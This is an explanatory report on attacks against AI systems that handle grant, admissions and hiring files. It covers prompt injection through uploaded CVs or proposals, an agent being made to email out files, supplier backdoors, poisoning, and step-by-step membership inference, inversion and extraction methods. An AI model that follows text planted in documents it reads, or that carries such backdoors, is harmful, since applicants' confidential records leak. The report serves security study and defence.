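# Data poisoning, model inversion and interface attacks on AI systems in institutional administration

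## What do these systems hold, and who could attack them?

Universities, research funders, journals and employers increasingly use *institutional AI systems*, which are software built around AI models, to sort, search, summarise and score what people send them. These systems mostly hold *application materials*, the proposals, CVs, manuscripts, references, transcripts and financial forms that people submit in order to be judged. People hand these over in confidence. A grant proposal may describe an experiment nobody has run yet, and a reference may contain an opinion its writer never meant the candidate to read.

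A thief can target such files without knowing anything about AI, and ordinary software flaws have already exposed applicants' records. The AI components add three more kinds of attack. *Data poisoning* means planting chosen items in the data a model learns from, or in the files it searches, to change what it does. *Model inversion* strictly means inferring features of training records from a model's outputs or internals, though many writers use the phrase for recovering any input from what a model computes. Two related attacks are *membership inference*, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and *training-data extraction*, which makes a model reproduce passages of that data word for word. An *interface attack* misuses a channel through which people or programs reach the system, such as a chat box, an upload form or a connected tool. The best-known example is *prompt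 injection*, in which a model treats text it received as data, such as a line in an uploaded CV, as an instruction.

### How the systems work

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures the error in each answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A supplier usually trains the model first on a huge collection of general text, then sells or gives away the result as a base model. *Fine-tuning* trains the base model further on an institution's own records. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses them to compute its answer from the input text, called the *prompt*.

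*Retrieval* gives a model access to an institution's files without training it on them. A program searches a collection of files, the *document store*, for passages relevant to a question and places them in the prompt before the model answers. The search usually compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To compare two embeddings u and v, software commonly computes their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The search can therefore match a question about battery recycling to a passage on recovering lithium even if the two share almost no words.

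Institutions combine these parts in different ways, and some systems only score or sort. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Yusuf had six freely downloadable models score 2,267 recent British grant applications and compared the results with the experts' scores. The best model reached a rank correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score, where 1 would mean an identical ranking, and 0.17 with the average panel score. Individual reviewers also agreed little with one another, with a correlation of 0.24, against 0.19 between the model and a single reviewer. Yusuf thought the models' scores were too weak to replace a panel but perhaps good enough to pick out the weakest proposals early. All six models were fairly small, so the figures are a poor guide to what stronger ones can do. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead uses embeddings to compare each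 proposal with reviewers' past publications. Its software suggests the reviewers who match most closely, and staff then check the suggestions (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, *Funding by Algorithm*, 2025).

A model fine-tuned on past files retains some information from them. The "La Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in southern Europe, has used such a model since 2023 to predict which biomedical proposals will fail. According to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, the foundation trains its models on the full scientific text of earlier proposals and their scores, leaves out personal data and applicants' research background, and retrains them every year on the newest batch. Two human reviewers check the proposals that look weak, and the foundation rejects a proposal only if both agree. In the pilot, one of the 86 proposals rejected this way still won funding. The foundation runs the system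 on private servers to keep proposals out of public view and out of other companies' training data, so it already treats leakage as a practical risk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation fine-tuned a language model to match publications to the grants that funded them, using data that included project descriptions and applicants' names.

An assistant answers staff questions from a document store. *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, divides this work into five stages: the software collects files, cuts them into passages and stores their embeddings, finds the passages nearest to a question, adds them to the prompt, and generates an answer. OWASP warns that the store of embeddings rarely enforces the permissions that protected the original files. These systems often lack an *object-level access check*, which tests on each request whether the user may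 see that particular record.

An agent also acts on its model's output, for example by sending a message or editing a record, without a person approving each action. OWASP treats this autonomy as a matter of degree, from a camera that opens a door to software that plans and acts in a loop unsupervised. For application materials, the important step comes early on that scale, when the system can send something out.

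### How widely institutions use them

Much of the demand comes from the volume of applications. Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced in September 2026 that it was changing its grant assessment to speed up decisions and respond to generative AI. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, adds that UKRI had already committed to sharply cutting processing times by 2031, and attributes the competition for grants to tighter budgets as well as AI-written bids. UKRI is also trialling AI that rejects proposals before review, reviews them, or assesses other reviews. The Research on Research Institute's *AI in Funding* records a talk on these trials by Ben Steyn, co-head of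 the UK's Metascience Unit.

At least one funding body went well beyond a trial. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications to a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research before any human saw them. Ten days later, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that, after a backlash, CRANE, the body running the call, said it would look again at every application.

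American colleges have been slower. In *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report a July 2025 survey of admissions offices, in which 33% used AI chatbots but only 5% used AI to sort applications, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them. Another 19% were considering using AI for this analysis, and 16% for scoring. The survey went to about 2,800 institutions and drew 345 responses. It did not ask what data the chatbots could access, so some may hold no applicant files.

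Employers have adopted AI faster, especially large ones. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% of their organisations used AI in HR, as did 60% of the very large ones. Recruiting was the most common area of use, at 27%. In March 2026, SHRM (2026) reported that seven of the ten most common uses were in recruiting, including screening résumés and matching candidates to jobs.

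### One proposal and its copies

A hypothetical research office illustrates the risks. It keeps 5,000 past proposals with their reviewers' scores and, much as "La Caixa" did, has fine-tuned a base model on them to estimate scores for new proposals. Its staff ask questions of an assistant that searches the same archive. Applicants upload files through a public portal, and each file goes into the document store. The assistant only answers questions for now, but it would become an agent if the office also let it send email and update records.

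Suppose a chemist uploads a proposal of 10,000 words. The portal saves the original file, and the indexing software cuts the text into 40 passages of, say, 250 words, each with its own embedding. At that rate, the office would hold 200,000 passages and as many embeddings for the whole archive. Whenever a staff member asks about battery research, some of the chemist's passages go into a prompt. If an outside supplier hosts the model, those passages leave the office in readable form, because the supplier's machines must be able to read the text to process it. Logs may keep the prompt and the answer for debugging. After the panel meets, the office adds the proposal and its score to the training set, and the chemist's text helps change the model's weights at the next fine-tuning.

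| Copy | What it contains | Attacks that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | The whole proposal with attachments | Ordinary software flaws, stolen logins, prompt injection of an agent that can open files |
| Text passages | The proposal in pieces | Probing questions to the assistant, prompt injection, database theft |
| Embeddings | Numbers that represent each passage | Inversion of embeddings by someone with a copy of the database |
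| Model weights | Traces of the text and its score | Membership inference, model inversion, training-data extraction |
| Prompts | A question plus the passages found for it | Prompt injection, interception, access at the supplier that hosts the model |
| Logs | Past prompts and answers | Database theft, access by staff or suppliers |

Model weights retain training data unevenly, and what they retain depends on the model. Nobody can open the weights and find the chemist's file there. Word-for-word extraction mainly concerns models that write text, because a scoring model returns only a number, but membership inference can work on either. The embeddings look harmless, but OWASP lists them as a separate target because an attacker who can read them may be able to reconstruct the passages without querying the model.

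If the chemist withdraws the proposal and a clerk deletes the file, the passages, embeddings and stored answers can remain, and the assistant can still retrieve them. Removing the proposal's influence from the weights with certainty would require retraining the model without it.

### Who could attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attackers by what they control: training data, the model itself, the documents a model takes in while running, or only the ability to send it queries. This is more useful to the research office than sorting them by motive, since a rival chemist and a criminal gang can do the same things with the same access.

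Submitting a file gives an applicant little access, but the file enters the document store, and the assistant may later place part of it in a prompt next to other people's passages. Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text in a file can act as a command. If the office retrains on new submissions, the applicant also contributes to the training data but cannot choose the score that goes with the text, because reviewers do that. Researchers call poisoning under this limit *clean-label* poisoning.

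A registered user, such as an outside reviewer with an account, can ask questions and study the answers. How much they can learn depends partly on how detailed the answers are. An attacker can learn more from a model that reports its confidence to several decimal places than from one that replies only "fund" or "reject". A registered user may also be an applicant, and then has both kinds of access.

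The supplier of the base model controls the weights before the office receives them, so a dishonest supplier could build in a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when someone gives a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning. An honest supplier may also train on poisoned data without knowing it. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list decides what later downloads from it will contain. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) estimate that gaining enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Those estimates cover only the poisoning of a public dataset, and an attacker would have to do much more to obtain a particular proposal from a particular office.

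A thief who has copied a database needs no further contact with the office. If the copy includes the passages, the thief can read them directly. If it has only the embeddings, the thief can try to infer the text offline for as long as it takes, and no query log will show it. A thief who also copied the scoring model has the strongest form of what NIST calls white-box access, which is knowledge of the system's internal workings, whereas an ordinary user sees only its answers.

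### Integrity and confidentiality

NIST describes an attack on *integrity* as one that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. An attack on *confidentiality* reveals information to someone who should not have it. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks under "privacy", because researchers use that word both for secrets about the model and for the records behind it. They also list attacks on availability, which stop other people using a system. For generative models they add misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on output.

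In the research office, an attack can compromise integrity without compromising confidentiality, or the reverse. An applicant who hides a request for a top score in white text attacks integrity. If the trick works, the ranking is wrong, but no proposal has leaked. A reviewer who gets the assistant to quote a competitor's budget attacks confidentiality, while every score stays correct.

Often, though, the first kind of attack makes the second possible. The clearest example is an agent that can open files and send email. If hidden text in an upload can change what the agent does, the text can make it send files. OWASP, following the programmer Simon Willison, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system in which material from an attacker reaches the model, the model has access to sensitive data, and something can carry data out. An assistant that cannot take actions may still meet these conditions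 if its answers can display a web link that carries information to the attacker's server.

Attackers can also work through the training data, though this is slower. A model learns its decision rules from that data, so whoever alters the data can alter the rules, including how strongly the model reacts to records it has seen before. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite experiments in which poisoning made a model markedly more vulnerable to membership inference. NIST's taxonomy accordingly lists backdoor poisoning and prompt injection under both integrity and privacy. However, one attack can also hinder another, as in work Wang and Luan report where a backdoor made the model harder to copy afterwards.

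The attacks can also happen in the reverse order. Someone who steals the scoring model can test thousands of manipulated proposals on the private copy, unobserved, and submit only the one that works.

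## Can a trained model be made to reveal the records it learned from?

Model inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction can all work to some degree even if nobody has tampered with the training data, but they differ in what the attacker must already know. Model inversion requires a few facts about a person, or only a label such as a name. Membership inference requires the record itself, while extraction can start without any record.

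### Model inversion

The term "model inversion" comes from research on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers publish models that predict the dose from these genes and facts such as age, height, weight and race, but often keep the patients' records private. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* whether someone could run such a model backwards and learn a patient's genes from the dose.

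They trained a simple linear model on 2,644 patients from an international research consortium and set aside 853 others. Their attacker has the model, a patient's actual dose and some basic facts about that patient. The attacker also knows how common each characteristic is in the data and how large the model's errors usually are, since studies often publish both.

The attacker first lists every complete record that fits the known facts, filling the gaps with each possible value, and runs each one through the model. Each record then gets a weight, which is higher if its values are common and if the predicted dose is close to the real one. Finally the attacker adds up the weights for each genotype and picks the genotype with the largest total. In symbols, this is the value t that maximises

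Σ π(y, f(x)) · Πᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the listed records x that have t as the missing value. Here f(x) is the predicted dose, y is the real dose, π(y, f(x)) is the probability of the real dose given that prediction, and pᵢ(xᵢ) is how common each value is. Say that a patient takes 20 mg a week, and that the model would predict 21 mg for one genotype and 40 mg for another. Unless the first genotype is very rare, it is much the better guess.

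Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, only about five percentage points less than a model trained specifically to predict the genotype. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing, which is right 75% of the time, because a linear model captures little about that gene.

The same procedure could work on a scoring model that uses structured fields. Someone who knows an applicant's score, age and department could try each value of a hidden field, such as the number of earlier rejections, and see which one best fits the score. This only works if the field affects the score and has few possible values.

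*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the idea to inputs with too many possible values to list. Its face-recognition models were trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people. The attacker has the model and knows a person's name, but has never seen a photograph of that person. The attack starts from a blank image and calculates how to change each pixel so that the model becomes slightly more confident that the image shows the named person. It makes that change and repeats the calculation until the confidence stops improving.

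The researchers then asked online workers to use the reconstructed face to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three models, skilled workers were right about 95% of the time, and all workers together averaged above 80%. Accuracy was lower for the other two models but still well above chance.

These faces were recognisable partly because each label belonged to one person. A funder's model has labels more like "fund" and "reject", each shared by thousands of applicants. Maximising its confidence in "fund" would at best produce a typical fundable proposal, not necessarily one that anyone wrote. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ten reconstruction attacks on image models, notes that other researchers have raised this objection to model inversion in general. Several later attacks search among the outputs of an image generator, which makes the results look more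 realistic but does not by itself make them anyone's real record.

### The population-inference objection

A model that predicts warfarin doses uses a relation between genes and doses that holds for people everywhere. If an attacker uses the model to guess the genotype of a patient in the study, the guess might have been just as accurate if that patient had not taken part. On this view, the model has revealed a fact about the population, as medical research is supposed to do, and has leaked nothing from the patient's record.

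Researchers can test this by running the same attack on people inside and outside the training data. For VKORC1, Fredrikson and colleagues found the attack three percentage points more accurate on patients the model had trained on than on others. The gap persisted when they divided the patients 100 different ways. So the objection is mostly right about warfarin, because the attack would have gained roughly 19 of its 22 points over guessing even against someone who never joined the study.

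The survey models in Fredrikson and colleagues' 2015 paper gave a very different result. One was a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions, built from a survey about how Americans like their steak. The survey also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The tree's public description listed how many respondents had followed each branch. Using these counts and a person's other answers, the attack identified 21% of those who had admitted cheating and wrongly identified no one. When the researchers trained new trees on random halves of the data, the attack was far more precise on people in the training half, which showed that taking part in the survey had exposed the respondents.

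A second useful comparison is with guesses made without the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks with *imputation*, the ordinary statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the values around it. In one test on Texas hospital records, the attacker had to name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the share of those guesses that were right, depending on how many similar records the attacker already had.

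| Records the attacker already had | Imputation, without the model | Attack by querying the model | Attack using the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker who already knew the population well gained almost nothing from the model. An attacker with only 50 records doubled the success rate by finding the units inside the model that responded most to ethnicity. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the earlier attacks they tested were mostly doing imputation, and that the main leak concerned the population rather than the individual training records. They still count this as a privacy risk, because a stranger can learn something sensitive about a person either way. But the chemist could not avoid that risk by keeping one proposal out of the archive. An attacker needs membership inference to find out what the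 archive leaks about the chemist in particular.

### Membership inference

Training reduces a model's *loss*, the measure of its error on an example, so a model tends to have a lower loss on examples it has trained on than on new ones. The simplest membership attack sets a loss threshold and classifies every record below it as a member of the training set.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested an attack that treats low loss as a sign that a record was in the training data. The target was a model that classifies small photographs. With members and non-members in equal numbers, the attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Some pictures are easy for any model to classify, whether or not it has seen them. Similarly,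 a model might accurately score a conventional proposal on a popular subject without having trained on it.

Carlini and colleagues therefore judged each record against its own standard. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses *shadow models*, also called reference models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target:

1. The attacker collects similar records and trains many shadow models, including the record in question in half of the training sets and leaving it out of the others.
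2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes p, its confidence in the correct answer for that record, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). This conversion makes the values follow a bell curve fairly closely.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
4. The attacker queries the real model with the record and compares the heights of the two curves at the resulting value. The higher the first curve is relative to the second, the stronger the evidence of membership.

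The attack requires the correct answer as well as the record, so someone testing a proposal would also have to know its score. It also takes computing power. The main experiments used up to 256 shadow models, although each model for the small photographs took only about six minutes to train. A version that takes less computation uses only shadow models trained without the record, and checks whether the real model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs.

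The *true-positive rate* of such an attack is the share of members it correctly identifies, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, the full attack identified 8.4% of members in the photograph test, the version that needs less computation identified 7.1%, and the simple threshold attack identified none. On a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, the full attack identified 1.4%.

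Average accuracy hides these differences. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss, but it seriously harms the people it identifies.

The false-positive rate has to be very low because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidate records, of which 5,000 were in the training set. With a true-positive rate of 7% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly accuses 350 members and wrongly accuses 95 of the 95,000 others. Its *precision*, the share of accusations that are right, is 350 out of 445, or 79%. If the false-positive rate rose to 1% and nothing else changed, there would be 950 wrong accusations and the precision would fall to 27%. In general,

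precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where π is the share of candidates who are members and TPR and FPR are the two rates.

### How well the attack works on carefully trained models

The best results for LiRA came from models that were much more confident on their training data than on new data, a fault called *overfitting*. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the original photograph test and found 10.3% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Standard measures against overfitting, such as randomly altering the pictures during training, cut this to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures cut it to 0.5%, and accuracy on new photographs rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. On a set of shopping records, which are more like an applicant database, measures against overfitting cut the share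 of members found from 4.5% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

The attacker must also decide how strong the evidence has to be before concluding that a record was used in training. Earlier tests set that threshold using the target model's own training records, which an outsider does not have. When Jebreel and Sánchez set it from shadow models instead, the attack became less reliable. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on the photograph model with measures against overfitting. Precision averaged 91% when 10% of the candidates were training records and 67% when 1% were, and it varied widely between target models. Repeating the whole procedure also produced a largely different set of records flagged as most exposed.

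Attacks on text models have had mixed results. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran LiRA on models trained from scratch on web text, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

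Fine-tuned models, which are closer to what an institution would build, appear more exposed. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on six sets of text, against 0.754 for the best earlier method. On one of the six, the attack identified 2.6% of the records used in fine-tuning at a 0.1% false-positive rate, nearly four times as many as the next best method. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model, and methods without a reference did little better than guessing. If an office fine-tunes a freely downloadable model, attackers can download the original and use it as the reference.

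The next table applies these rates to the same 100,000 candidates, 5,000 of whom are members. All four rates come from tests in which the researchers knew who the members were, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

| Target model | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, cheaper LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 7.1% | 355 | 95 | 79% |
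| Photographs, pretrained and guarded against overfitting (Jebreel and Sánchez) | 0.5% | 26 | 95 | 21% |
| Shopping records, guarded against overfitting (Jebreel and Sánchez) | 0.8% | 41 | 95 | 30% |
| Fine-tuned text model (*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*) | 2.6% | 130 | 95 | 58% |

### What membership discloses

Knowing that someone's record is in the research office's training set shows that they applied. A scientist may not want her current employer to know she is applying for a job elsewhere, and a company may not want competitors to know which field it is entering. Membership can disclose more when everyone in the set has something in common. If a model was trained only on applications to a hardship fund, membership of its training set would show that someone had asked for financial help.

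*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that researchers have exaggerated the danger. Domingo-Ferrer also co-wrote the re-test of LiRA, so the two papers are not independent. He argues that most training sets cover only part of a population, so an attacker can seldom be sure of anything. If an attacker knows only someone's age, job and postcode and finds a matching record in the training set, it may belong to another person with the same details, and the target can plausibly deny being in the set. If the set covers everyone, learning that someone is in it reveals nothing new. The attacker might still learn a hidden detail about the target, but only if that detail is the same in all the matching records.

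This argument is persuasive for short records made up of common values, but much weaker for a 10,000-word proposal, whose text is unlike anyone else's. However, anyone who can test the whole text has already read it, so they learn only that the office trained on it. These people are former collaborators, reviewers who kept a copy and rivals who have seen a draft.

An attacker who has all of a record except the requested budget could also use membership inference to find the missing figure. They would make one version of the record for each plausible figure and see which version looks most like a member of the training data. With 20 possible figures, that means 20 tests. Domingo-Ferrer points out that this kind of guessing soon becomes impractical as the number of possibilities grows. Finding an item that carries 64 bits of information by trying every possibility is as hard as breaking a random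 64-bit key. A paragraph of original text carries far more than 64 bits, so an attacker can recover one only if the model supplies the words.

### Memorisation and extraction

Text models can do so because they sometimes *memorise* their training data. Wen and colleagues use a definition that measures how much the model's answer on one example depends on having trained on it:

memorisation = Pr[correct answer, trained with the example] − Pr[correct answer, trained without it].

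If a scoring model gave a proposal its true score 90% of the time after training on it, but only 30% of the time after training without it, its memorisation of that proposal would be 0.6, the difference between the two rates. A text model can memorise each next word in a passage in a similar way, and if it memorises enough of them in a row, it can write out the passage.

An extraction attack typically has two stages. The attacker first gets the model to produce a large amount of text, either freely or by continuing the beginning of a document. Most of this text will be invented, so the attacker then has to work out which parts come from the training data. Wang and Luan cite work showing that membership inference can do this. It has to be precise, because a false positive means mistaking convincing invented text for training data. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large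 Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard than word-for-word copying. It counts a training passage as extracted if some prompt produces text similar enough to it, so the number of successes depends partly on how much similarity the researcher requires.

Larger models memorise more of their training data, a finding Zhao and colleagues trace to early experiments that recovered exact passages from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They also describe tests in which researchers plant marked sequences in the training data and find that models reproduce them more readily the more often they have appeared. Fine-tuning on a small archive makes such repetition likely. If the office trains for five passes over its 5,000 proposals, each proposal appears five times. If the chemist was rejected once and resubmitted nearly the same text, most of that text appears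 ten times. Standard paragraphs about a university's laboratories may recur hundreds of times, but they are of little value to an attacker.

According to Zhao and colleagues, models also disproportionately memorise rare or oddly formatted passages, and email addresses and phone numbers are especially easy to extract. A low average rate of memorisation can therefore be misleading, since the few passages that leak may be the ones that identify people. The most original proposals may also be more exposed than routine ones, because their text is more unusual.

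Researchers disagree about whether careful training prevents models from revealing their training records. Domingo-Ferrer discusses an experiment in which models memorised planted random sequences early in training. Neither stopping early nor using *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, solved the problem. A later study found that well-chosen combinations of such measures protected privacy with less loss of accuracy than differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record. Domingo-Ferrer attributes the conflict partly to the planted sequences, which were so unlike normal text that the models looked worse than they would on ordinary records. That may be true of a methods section in standard scientific English, but a bank account number or a private phone number closely resembles a planted random sequence.

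### Gradient inversion

Institutions may want a better model than any of them could train alone but refuse to pool their applicants' files. *Federated learning* seems to offer a way round this. A coordinator sends every institution the same model. Each institution trains it on its own files, which it does not share, and sends back only the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change.

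But the gradient depends on the files, and the coordinator knows the model that produced it. In *gradient inversion*, a dishonest coordinator starts with random text, calculates the gradient it would have produced, and compares this with the gradient the institution sent. The coordinator then adjusts the text repeatedly until the two gradients nearly match, at which point the text may closely resemble the real file. In the simplest case, the coordinator can tell which words the files contain with hardly any searching, because the model stores a row of numbers for each word or word fragment, and only the rows for words in the files receive an update.

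For years gradient inversion worked better on images than on text, because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but not a word. Recovering the right words in the wrong order is also of limited use. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems by alternating between two searches, each starting from the other's latest result. One adjusts the numbers that represent the words, while also estimating which parts of the network were switched off by dropout. The other rearranges the recovered words.

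The attack recovered up to 92.9% of the private text in standard tests. It also worked when the researchers turned on dropout and froze the numbers that represent each word, as a cautious institution might. In that setting, it beat the best earlier method by as much as 48.5 percentage points. The attack still worked when each update combined up to 128 texts. Feng and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, fairly small models from 2018 and 2019, on tasks that assign a label to a text. A consortium of funders might use similar models to score proposals, though they are old technology for a chatbot.

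Gradient inversion recovers the most text of the attacks on unpoisoned models described here, but the attacker needs the most privileged access. Ordinary users of the finished model never see gradients, so the risk comes from whoever runs the joint training or anyone who can intercept an institution's updates.

### What the research office would risk

The main risk from the office's scoring model is membership inference, although starting from a pretrained base gives the model some protection. The worked example may still understate the danger to one person, since a rival would probably not test 100,000 strangers. Suppose a rival has both the chemist's proposal and its score, and already thinks there is a 50% chance that the chemist applied. With the same 7% and 0.1% rates, a positive result would raise that probability to about 99%, while a negative result would lower it only to about 48%,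 because the attack misses most members.

The office can reduce what outsiders learn by restricting access to the scores, but this doesn't help once someone has stolen the model. The thief can then run unlimited tests and use the stronger attacks on the model's internals. Retraining every year creates another risk. Wen and colleagues describe an attack on image models that compares a model's outputs before and after an update to reconstruct the examples added in between. For the office, those examples would be the latest round of proposals.

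Fine-tuning a model that writes text is riskier, because the model can reproduce text it has memorised. A reviewer who remembers the first sentence of a competitor's methods section could type it in and ask the model to continue. The continuation might be the real text or a plausible invention, and the reviewer might not be able to tell which. Everyone who uses the model shares the same weights, so the office has no simple way to let one member of staff see the chemist's words while hiding them from another.

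## Can poisoned data make a model leak other people's records?

An attacker who can add items to a model's training data, rather than only study the finished model, can make other people's records easier to detect and sometimes easier to read. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of attack and compared it to older computer security cases where permission to write gave an attacker a way to read. In some older web browsers, for example, an attacker could send someone a crafted email and use it to read that person's other emails.

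### Making one record stand out

Tramèr and colleagues describe the attack as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker:

1. The challenger collects a training set and secretly picks one target from a list of possibilities, which the attacker knows.
2. The attacker gives the challenger some poisoned items.
3. The challenger trains a model on the training set, the target and the poisoned items together.
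4. The attacker queries the finished model and guesses the target. A correct guess wins.

Without step 2, this is the ordinary game with no poisoning. For membership inference, the list's only two entries are the record in question and no record at all. If the attacker wants to learn a hidden field, the list holds one version of the record for each value the field could take. Either way, the attacker poisons the data once, before training, and can only query the model afterwards.

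To learn whether the chemist applied, the rival needs poison that makes the chemist's own submission affect the model as much as possible. Adding many copies of the proposal makes the task harder, because they hide the small effect that the chemist's submission would have had. If the rival submitted the proposal 20 times, the research office's model would certainly learn it well, but it would learn it just as well if the chemist had never applied, so its answers would give the rival no clue.

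A *nearest-neighbour classifier*, for example, labels a new item by majority vote among the k most similar items in its training data. Suppose k is 5 and the correct label for the chemist's proposal is "fund". The rival adds four exact copies of the proposal to the training data, two labelled "fund" and two labelled "reject", and a fifth copy with one word changed, also labelled "reject". The rival then asks the model to classify the proposal.

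| Is the chemist's proposal in the training data? | The five nearest items | Votes | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The original and the four exact copies | 3 fund, 2 reject | Fund |
| No | The four exact copies and the altered copy | 2 fund, 3 reject | Reject |

The original record breaks the tie, so the answer shows with certainty whether the office trained on it. The method works for any odd k. The attacker adds k − 1 exact copies, half with each label, and one altered copy. It requires only that no other record in the data is as similar to the original as the altered copy is.

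Neural networks don't classify by counting votes, so Tramèr and colleagues used a less exact version of the attack. They added copies of the target to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, and the correctly labelled original becomes an exception with an unusually strong effect. For one picture of a ship, confidence in the right label was 99.99% to 100% in models trained on the picture and 99.98% to 100% in models that weren't, too close to tell apart reliably. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% with the picture and 0% to 2.4% without it, so confidence above 2.4% showed that a model had trained on the picture.

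They then ran LiRA, the membership attack that uses shadow models, on 250 randomly chosen pictures. Eight mislabelled copies of a picture, about 0.02% of the dataset, raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even a single copy raised the true-positive rate by three-quarters. The copies had to share one wrong label, because spreading them over several made the attack less successful than no poisoning at all.

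Poisoning did the most harm to the records that had been safest. Among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to detect, four copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%, while the rate rose little for pictures that already stood out. A conventional proposal may therefore lose the protection of being conventional if someone targets it. Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 copies, an attack that used a single fixed threshold and no shadow models found 43% of members.

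The rival in the earlier example thinks there is a 50% chance that the chemist applied. With a true-positive rate of 59%, a negative result lowers that probability to about 29%, instead of 48%, and a positive result raises it to 99.8%.

But the rival needs new poisoned items for every target. Testing all 100,000 candidates from the earlier example would take 800,000 poisoned items, in a training set with only 5,000 real ones. The rival also needs the target, or something close to it, before the office trains the model. In the picture tests, using a lookalike instead of the target cut the true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6, so an early draft of a proposal might be good enough.

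### Hidden fields and secret numbers

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a model that predicts people's income from demographic records. The attacker knew every detail in a person's record except gender, and added altered copies of the record to the training data. Half of the copies listed the person as male and half as female, all with the wrong income. With 16 copies, the attack identified 30% of the women at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 1% of them without poisoning. The unpoisoned attack was less accurate than inferring gender from the person's other details, but with four or more copies the attack was more accurate. This suggests that the poisoned model leaked something from the person's own record as well as a pattern in the population.

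Language models can leak longer secrets. In another experiment, the researchers planted a random six-digit number after a known passage of about 500 characters, and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it along with text from Wikipedia. The attacker tries the passage with each of the million possible numbers and ranks them by how likely the model finds them. Any model finds some numbers likely, such as 123456, so the attacker corrects for this by comparing the scores with those of shadow models. The measure of success is *exposure*:

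exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

Exposure is zero if the true number comes last in the ranking, and about 19.9 bits if it comes first. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

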